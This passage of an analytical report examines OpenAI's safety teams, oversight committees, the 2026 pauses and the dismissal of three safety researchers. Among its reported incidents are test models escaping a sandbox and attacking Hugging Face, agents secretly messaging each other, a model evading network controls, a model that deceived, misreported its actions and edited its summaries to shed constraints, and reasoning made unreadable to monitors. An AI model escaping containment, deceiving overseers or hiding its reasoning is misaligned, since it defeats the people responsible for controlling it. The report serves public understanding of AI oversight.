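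The staff arguably never had a fair chance to judge. They had not seen Sutskever's memo, and they had a weekend to decide, in public, on a letter that their own executives had helped to organise. I give this some weight, and a secret ballot after a proper hearing might have gone differently. But Sutskever and Murati, who knew the case against Altman best, both signed. Sutskever had written the memo, and Murati had first-hand complaints of her own. By Sunday evening the directors had also, in her words, "walked me through all the reasons". By then both seem to have been more worried about losing the company than about who ran it. That worry came from the threat to leave, so more evidence would not have removed it.

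A second reply is that safety researchers were a small minority of the 770, so the letter is weak evidence of how a body of safety researchers would behave. But only 23 employees did not sign, which limits how much this can explain. If OpenAI had, say, 60 people working on safety, at least 37 of them signed, and a majority must have signed if there were more than 46. Restricting the vote to safety staff would probably not have changed the outcome that weekend, at least while they held the same kind of shares as everyone else and had to sign in public.

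It might change the outcome of smaller disputes. The dismissal of a chief executive put the value of the whole company at stake, while most disputes over research do not. If publishing an awkward paper would lower OpenAI's value by 0.5%, the employee in the illustration would lose $10,000 on paper, compared with $1.6 million if Altman stays away, and a colleague paid only in cash would lose nothing. Many researchers would accept a $10,000 loss for a finding they believed in.

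OpenAI's valuation had grown to $852 billion by May 2026, and the company was preparing to list its shares, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. Ignoring dilution from new shares, the same holding would be worth nearly $20 million at that valuation, and the same awkward paper would cost the holder almost $100,000.

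## OpenAI's safety teams and oversight committees, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work, over four years.

### The computing pledge

People familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune in May 2024 that it never came close to receiving that share, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly the same month that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI published no figures for what the team used, so these accounts are the main evidence.

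The promise was also looser than it sounds. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company was growing fast. If its computing power doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so executives could refuse a request in 2024 and still maintain that the rest was coming.

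Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI said it was integrating the team more deeply into its other research. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* quotes Leike's complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he had made the complaint while giving up a senior job.

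### Two more teams close

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, in October 2024. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. He wrote that OpenAI's limits on publishing had become too much for him, although he thought some limits were reasonable. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

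The Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The company called this a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026).

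Panda describes the mission alignment team's purpose as keeping OpenAI's models safe and aligned with human values. But a company spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*, called it a support function that helped employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. If the spokesperson is right, the team did little or no safety research, and its closure is much weaker evidence of the company's priorities than the end of Superalignment.

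### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety work back into its research organisation. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, announced his departure that month. Achiam left too, as did Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. She had been there for less than a year and was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

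The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. The company called the change streamlining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

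OpenAI later denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Both sides seem to agree that senior specialists now handle separate risks, but disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team.

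The three safety leaders' departures are hard to interpret. OpenAI was losing senior people generally, and Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left during the year, including the heads of applications and revenue. None of the three is known to have left over a disagreement about safety, but their replacements had to build their authority during the most serious safety incident in the company's history.

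### Separate teams or safety staff inside other teams

OpenAI's general argument for these changes is that safety work is more effective when it is done close to the people who build the models. Suppose a training method accidentally rewards a model for hiding its mistakes. A safety researcher on the training team might notice in the first week and change the method. A separate, central team that receives the model three months later might find the fault only when fixing it means repeating an expensive training run. Such a team can also become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", as The Next Web puts it, while the engineers who know the model best never have to assess its dangers.

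The main argument for a separate safety team is that its researchers don't report to a manager whose job is to get a model finished. Such a manager has good reason to prefer work that helps finish it, and researchers who report to that manager may be less willing to keep raising a problem. A separate team can also see patterns across projects, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible for a missed danger.

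Each side can cite what happened at OpenAI that summer. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team had noticed in May that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another were exchanging messages, but did not grasp the significance. On June 27 staff traced other suspicious activity to the same evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

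People close to the work saw the warning signs but misjudged them. A team responsible for catastrophic risks as a whole might have connected these signs, but it would have needed prompt access to incident reports and someone with the authority to stop the evaluation. Having such a team was not enough, since Preparedness still existed in May and June.

OpenAI describes its current arrangement as one in which specialists for each risk report to a head of safety, which combines the two approaches. This could give researchers early access to models without letting the people responsible for a launch decide their pay and promotion. It doesn't protect them from executives higher up. Executives could refuse Superalignment's requests for chips even though it was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise of resources.

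### Three oversight bodies

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed an open letter to the bodies they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, named the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

| Body | Members | Who appoints them | Powers | Answers to |
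|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors of the OpenAI Foundation, with Zico Kolter as chair | The Foundation's board | Can require safety measures, including halting a release | The Foundation's board |
| Safety Advisory Group | Leaders from across the company | OpenAI's leadership | Reviews risk findings and recommends safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| Mission Advisory Council | No public description | No public description | No public description | No public description |

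The letter appears to contain the only public mention of the Mission Advisory Council. The council's name suggests that it gives advice, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed this or identified its members.

**The Safety and Security Committee.** OpenAI created this committee in May 2024, shortly after Superalignment ended. Altman led it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The other members included the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the executives in charge of alignment, preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards and would then make recommendations to the board, Carrier Management (2024) reported. Its role was therefore advisory, and its members included executives who were reviewing their own work.

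In September 2024, Altman and the other executives left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company resolved its safety concerns.

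Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including the harm that badly designed chatbots can do to people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). This breadth adds to the workload of a few part-time directors.

OpenAI set up the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, describes it as an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. Staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and another on the planned safeguards. The group reviews both, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

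The group's formal independence is very limited. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, can renew those terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation. If a member keeps giving unwelcome advice, leadership can let their term end without stating a cause.

A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed in May 2026 to meet California and EU rules. The Safety Advisory Group and several executives can both propose changes to it, and the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are required. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", wording that does not require the committee's consent.

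Not For Private Gain calls this policy a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer policy, but some of its strongest promises appear only in the Preparedness Framework, including the promise to stop developing a model with the most dangerous capabilities until suitable safeguards exist. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that the older one covers what it does beyond its legal duties. That division may be sensible, but it means executives can drop a voluntary promise with less legal risk than a legally binding one.

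### What the attorneys general fixed in writing

To restructure in October 2025, OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. They did not object to the new structure, which removed the cap on investors' profits, but they secured 20 concessions. California recorded these in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection.

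The main rule for safety is that the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. This is much stricter than the ordinary rule for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance several interests. The agreements also made the following commitments, according to Not For Private Gain:

- The Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
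- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but can observe the company's board meetings.
- At least one other director will sit only on the Foundation's board within a year.
- The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
- The company publishes a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must approve certain major changes in writing, including a change to the mission, and give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of some of them.

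These commitments are harder to cancel than the Superalignment pledge, because executives can't change them alone and a state official can act if the company breaks them. But the contract that gives the committee its right of approval isn't public, and OpenAI hasn't said what it counts as a safety matter. If executives refuse a safety team's request for more chips, they could call that a budget decision, and the mission-only rule, which covers safety decisions, might not apply.

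The agreements do little for individual researchers, because the published commitments do not protect any line of research or give employees a right to publish or to a hearing before dismissal.

The committee may also lack the means to investigate for itself. Asked in the Musk trial in May 2026 whether the Foundation had its own safety research staff, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His answer suggests that the committee relies almost entirely on what the company tells it.

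### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026 addressed part of this weakness. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. A director with this background is much more likely to notice when a safety report leaves out an important test.

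Christiano also appears to meet the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, because he is only an observer on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, sit on both boards and run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

Christiano also works for the government as a senior technical adviser, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This reduces the conflict of interest but keeps one of the government's best-qualified people away from its model testing. Christiano was once an OpenAI safety researcher, but the current researchers did not choose him and have no power to keep him on the board.

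### The August pause

The first major test of these arrangements in 2026 came before any release. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework.

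OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

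The pause and the new safeguards were both a substantial burden. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This happens to match the figure in the Superalignment pledge, but researchers can't use the computing power set aside for monitoring to study questions of their choice.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had not yet done so. It kept many Astra projects on hold but let some training and testing continue under its new security rules, and it restarted its largest run on August 28. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should have written in advance. In OpenAI's defence, the evidence about Astra was still preliminary in August. The framework seems to have produced real restraint, although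 OpenAI decided for itself how much of a halt the framework required.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20 another research model got around OpenAI's network controls during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account.

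During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

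Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that she also described a trade-off between making a model persistent on hard tasks and keeping it within the limits a user has set. A more persistent model is a better product, so OpenAI gave up commercial value by holding this one back. The timing was also awkward because the company's developer conference was the next day.

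This is good evidence that safety findings can delay a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they can prevail against the company's commercial interest. That's because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work or does things they never authorised, and a serious accident could have damaged OpenAI's planned stock market listing. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

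### Who made the decisions

OpenAI has not said who ordered the August pause, and its announcement uses "we" throughout. Altman publicly explained the decision by writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Pachocki and the safety lead Mia Glaese also spoke for the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group helps judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it probably took part in assessing Astra, but the announcement doesn't mention the group.

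Staff may have somewhat influenced the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw them as a direct result of the July letter in which employees of the leading companies asked for a way to slow development. The attack explains the pauses equally well, since it prompted both the letter and the new safeguards.

Jain gave the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't show that Jain had the power to make the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also attributes the pauses and the decision to shelve the model to the company as a whole. It says a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This wording doesn't require the advisory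 group to see every case.

No public evidence shows that any committee overruled an executive in these decisions. The best evidence that the Safety and Security Committee used its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

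The lack of resistance has two plausible explanations. The committee may have asked only for delays that executives were already willing to accept, or executives may have cooperated because they knew the committee could impose the delays anyway. In the second case, the veto worked without being used. Details of the two requests might show which explanation is right, but OpenAI hasn't released them. The campaign has asked the company to include them in its first annual report on its mission, which had not appeared by September 2026.

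It is also unclear whether the committee knew about the escape attempts before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation that followed. The committee has authority over model development as well as release, but it can do little with that authority during a training run if its members learn about a problem only from a later report.

Staff have one power to stop work quickly, and they don't have to persuade the chief executive before using it. Under the August rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

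OpenAI's practice lagged far behind this rule in the September incident. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, though someone still has to give the order.

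## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, as its September pause was ending, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say this was a pretext, and that they lost their jobs for raising concerns and working closely with outside safety groups. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But OpenAI was able to remove three prominent researchers in one afternoon, apparently without a written reason or a hearing.

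### Keeping models' reasoning readable

All three had worked on chain-of-thought monitorability. Many AI models write out intermediate steps in words before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read those steps for signs that the model is planning to cheat. A company can also design a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can easily read. Such a model may be more capable, but it leaves a monitor with less to check.

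In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to preserve readable reasoning, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Korbak and colleagues describe their later jobs at OpenAI in their open letter. Korbak helped write the company's safety strategy and looked into why monitorability dropped in its Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni tested models for misalignment. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July staff letter adopted.

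Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel of about two dozen staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

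Korbak had a different reason for dealing with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. The two talked on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's leaders disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR wasn't getting enough access.

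### From a leak to three dismissals

On September 1, the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", although he also worried publicly about a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including the three researchers, whom it also asked to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

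About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He learned afterwards that the other two had also been dismissed.

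Koch, Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner point out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on AI safety, which included a commitment to work with an independent evaluator. The timing was embarrassing for OpenAI, but a promise to work with evaluators doesn't let each employee decide what to tell them.

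### The two accounts

The researchers published their letter on October 8. OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduces in full, and OpenAI spokespeople gave reporters further details.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | They were not the source and don't know who was | The published statement doesn't accuse any of them of being the source |
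| Contact with outside researchers | It was part of their jobs, and they never shared confidential information | They handled sensitive information outside established procedures, and not only in work with an outside evaluator |
| Disappearing messages on Signal | A basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use wasn't the sole reason |
| An executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not the problem |
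| The real reason | Safety advocacy and closeness to outside groups | Repeated violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter describes |

OpenAI has a reasonable case on the use of Signal. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) lists using unapproved communication channels and mishandling restricted data as examples of misconduct. Disappearing messages protect an employee whose phone is stolen, but they also stop an employer from checking what the employee sent. However, a missing message isn't evidence that the employee shared confidential information.

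The researchers' strongest argument is that OpenAI gave them too little detail about what they had done wrong. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Korbak wrote that the company cited the way he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done or when, and put nothing in writing. The need to protect secrets could explain why OpenAI has told the public so little, but not why it withheld details from the researchers, who would already know any secret they had shared. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as the risk that a written explanation would become evidence in a lawsuit.

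Open criticism alone seems an unlikely cause of the dismissals, since OpenAI evidently tolerated a good deal of it. Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter on pacing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so.

The three stood out because their safety work involved discussing sensitive subjects with outsiders. It is hard to agree with other companies on limits to a type of model design without discussing the design, or to help an outside investigation without telling the investigators a lot. The same conversation could be both safety work and a breach of secrecy rules, so the usual question of which one OpenAI punished them for is difficult to answer even in principle.

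OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three mishandled, or who received it. Korbak and colleagues mention rumours inside the company about a leaked board-level memo, which they say nobody raised with them. It is also unclear who approved the dismissals, or whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about them in advance.

If some of the other employees whom the security team questioned had used Signal in the same way but had not campaigned for safety measures, and they kept their jobs, that would be good evidence of retaliation. But if OpenAI has a message in which one of the three gave away part of Astra's design, most technology companies would have dismissed that person too.

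### What a hearing could have added

Under OpenAI's policy, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved, discusses the findings with staff such as HR, and then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI promises that the process will be fair to the people under investigation, but the policy doesn't mention a hearing before colleagues or an appeal. A tenured professor facing dismissal would have received written charges and a hearing before other academics, and the governing board would have reviewed the result.

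If Balesni was accused of revealing something about Astra in his August proposal, a written charge would have identified the passage. He could then have named the person who authorised him to share it, and a panel could have asked that person whether they had. The process might have taken an afternoon. Without that check, both sides can tell the public that they followed the rules.

OpenAI could have held such a hearing without revealing trade secrets about Astra to competitors. It could have held the hearing in private, before researchers who already knew the design, and let the accused bring an adviser who had signed a confidentiality agreement. An appeal could have gone to directors who didn't work for the company.

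The company couldn't reasonably adopt the rule that a professor normally keeps working while the case continues. An actual leaker could copy a model design in minutes, so the company would need to cut off the researcher's access at once, perhaps while continuing full pay. It also couldn't publish the full record or invite outside scholars to testify about a secret design.

Colleagues might also judge more harshly in a company than in a university. A professor's colleagues lose nothing when a donor's secret gets out, but OpenAI researchers own shares that could fall in value if a rival learned how Astra works. A panel might well have dismissed all three, but the remaining staff would have known what the three had done wrong.

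### Earlier disputes over leaks and silence

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, where Izmailov had also spent time. Mowshowitz recounts Aschenbrenner's claim that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Aschenbrenner, unlike the three researchers dismissed in 2026, says OpenAI told him exactly which action led to his dismissal.

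OpenAI also put pressure on people who left. It asked them to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 and believed he was giving up nearly $2 million. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back equity from former staff who criticised it. William Saunders, a former Superalignment researcher who had signed, still told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions by giving an interview.

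In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to do the following:

- stop using agreements that ban criticism
- create a way for staff to take concerns to directors, regulators and independent watchdogs
- support open criticism
- promise not to retaliate against people who go public after those channels fail

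Joshua Achiam, then a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". OpenAI's leaders made much the same argument in October 2026. Achiam had a point, since a team that expects every draft to leak will write less down. But as TIME pointed out, the argument partly depends on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly.

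Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. In July 2024, five senators asked Altman about staff contracts that might have discouraged people from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

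Sayidali and colleagues add a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. As in the October case, outsiders can't tell whether the company's stated reason was the real one.

### What the law would have covered

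Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. The signers of the 2024 letter complained that many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. Newer rules fill part of this gap, but they mainly protect reports to managers and public authorities. The October dispute was largely about conversations with private researchers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain staff who report serious dangers. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably covered all three researchers but would leave out most of OpenAI's other staff. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate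 or fix the problem, but not to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

SB 53 protects employees who report concerns only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken that law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Korbak's internal warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents might qualify, though OpenAI could reply that a general decline in monitorability isn't a specific danger.

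If Korbak showed that a protected warning had contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for a legitimate reason. It would probably have to produce the details it has so far withheld. SB 53 could therefore help the researchers if the real reason for their dismissal was what they told their managers, but much less if it was what they told Greenblatt or METR.

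Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. OpenAI explains in the European appendix to its policy that people who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

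The directive probably would not have covered this case. OpenAI applies the appendix only in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees, and the three researchers appear to have worked in the United States. Even in Europe, a private exchange with a researcher at a nonprofit is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. It is also unclear whether building a hard-to-monitor model violates the AI Act.

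Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security flaws, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, days before the dismissals, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

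The bill as introduced would protect reports to federal officials, members of Congress and supervisors. If it had been law in September, it might have covered Korbak's warnings to his managers, and unlike SB 53, its protection would not have depended on his job. It is unclear whether it would have covered his messages to Greenblatt.

Congress would need to start again on the bill if it doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and that many voters said AI had influenced their choice. The election results may improve the chances of a new law, although Grassley, a Republican, will no longer chair the committee that handles the bill.

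OpenAI's policy bans retaliation against staff who raise safety concerns in good faith, and it lets them report to public authorities without telling the company first. AIWI, a group that advocates for AI whistleblowers, found that OpenAI had made important progress by giving its compliance team the central role and treating AI safety as a separate category of concern. But when an employee alleges retaliation, the company investigates itself. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. The October dispute is about which of these the three researchers did, and under the policy OpenAI's managers decide.

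### Flagging a misbehaving model

On September 16, two weeks before the dismissals, OpenAI announced a new process for disclosing safety problems. Any employee can flag model behavior that developers did not intend and ask the company to publish the case. The safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no deadline.

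The company released six reports along with the new process, so the process does lead to some publication. One report described an unreleased model that edited the summaries it used to continue its work, in order to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. But employees can only request disclosure, and technical staff decide whether to disclose.

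This process would hardly have helped the three researchers. It deals with incidents, such as a model that hides a mistake, while Balesni's proposal was about the kind of model that companies should build next. Flagging an incident also doesn't give anyone permission to discuss it with METR. An employee whose request the company turns down can still only drop the matter, go to a regulator or risk dismissal for talking to outsiders.

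### Fear among colleagues and pressure from outside

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next "without being told why". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, told employees of AI companies that they could be dismissed at any moment and should think carefully about what they work on.

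This is weak evidence of how common the fear is, because all of it comes from people who have left, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did damage. Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case, which could mean that they were afraid, agreed with the company, or thought it wise to stay out of a colleague's employment dispute. The number of safety concerns staff raised each month before and after October would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

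The fear is plausible because the rules are unclear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told employees in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear written rules would make it easier for staff to talk to an evaluator without guessing what might get them fired.

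The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November it named METR among the outside groups whose staff would assess its safety from inside the company.

On October 29, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of November 13 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

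The representatives also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If so, those employees used the internal channels that OpenAI asks its staff to use, and executives still put the launch schedule first.

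California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If the case reaches discovery, Bonta could ask for records of what staff warned about and how executives responded. Those records might reveal more about how OpenAI treats internal warnings than anything OpenAI or the researchers have published about the dismissals.

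## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

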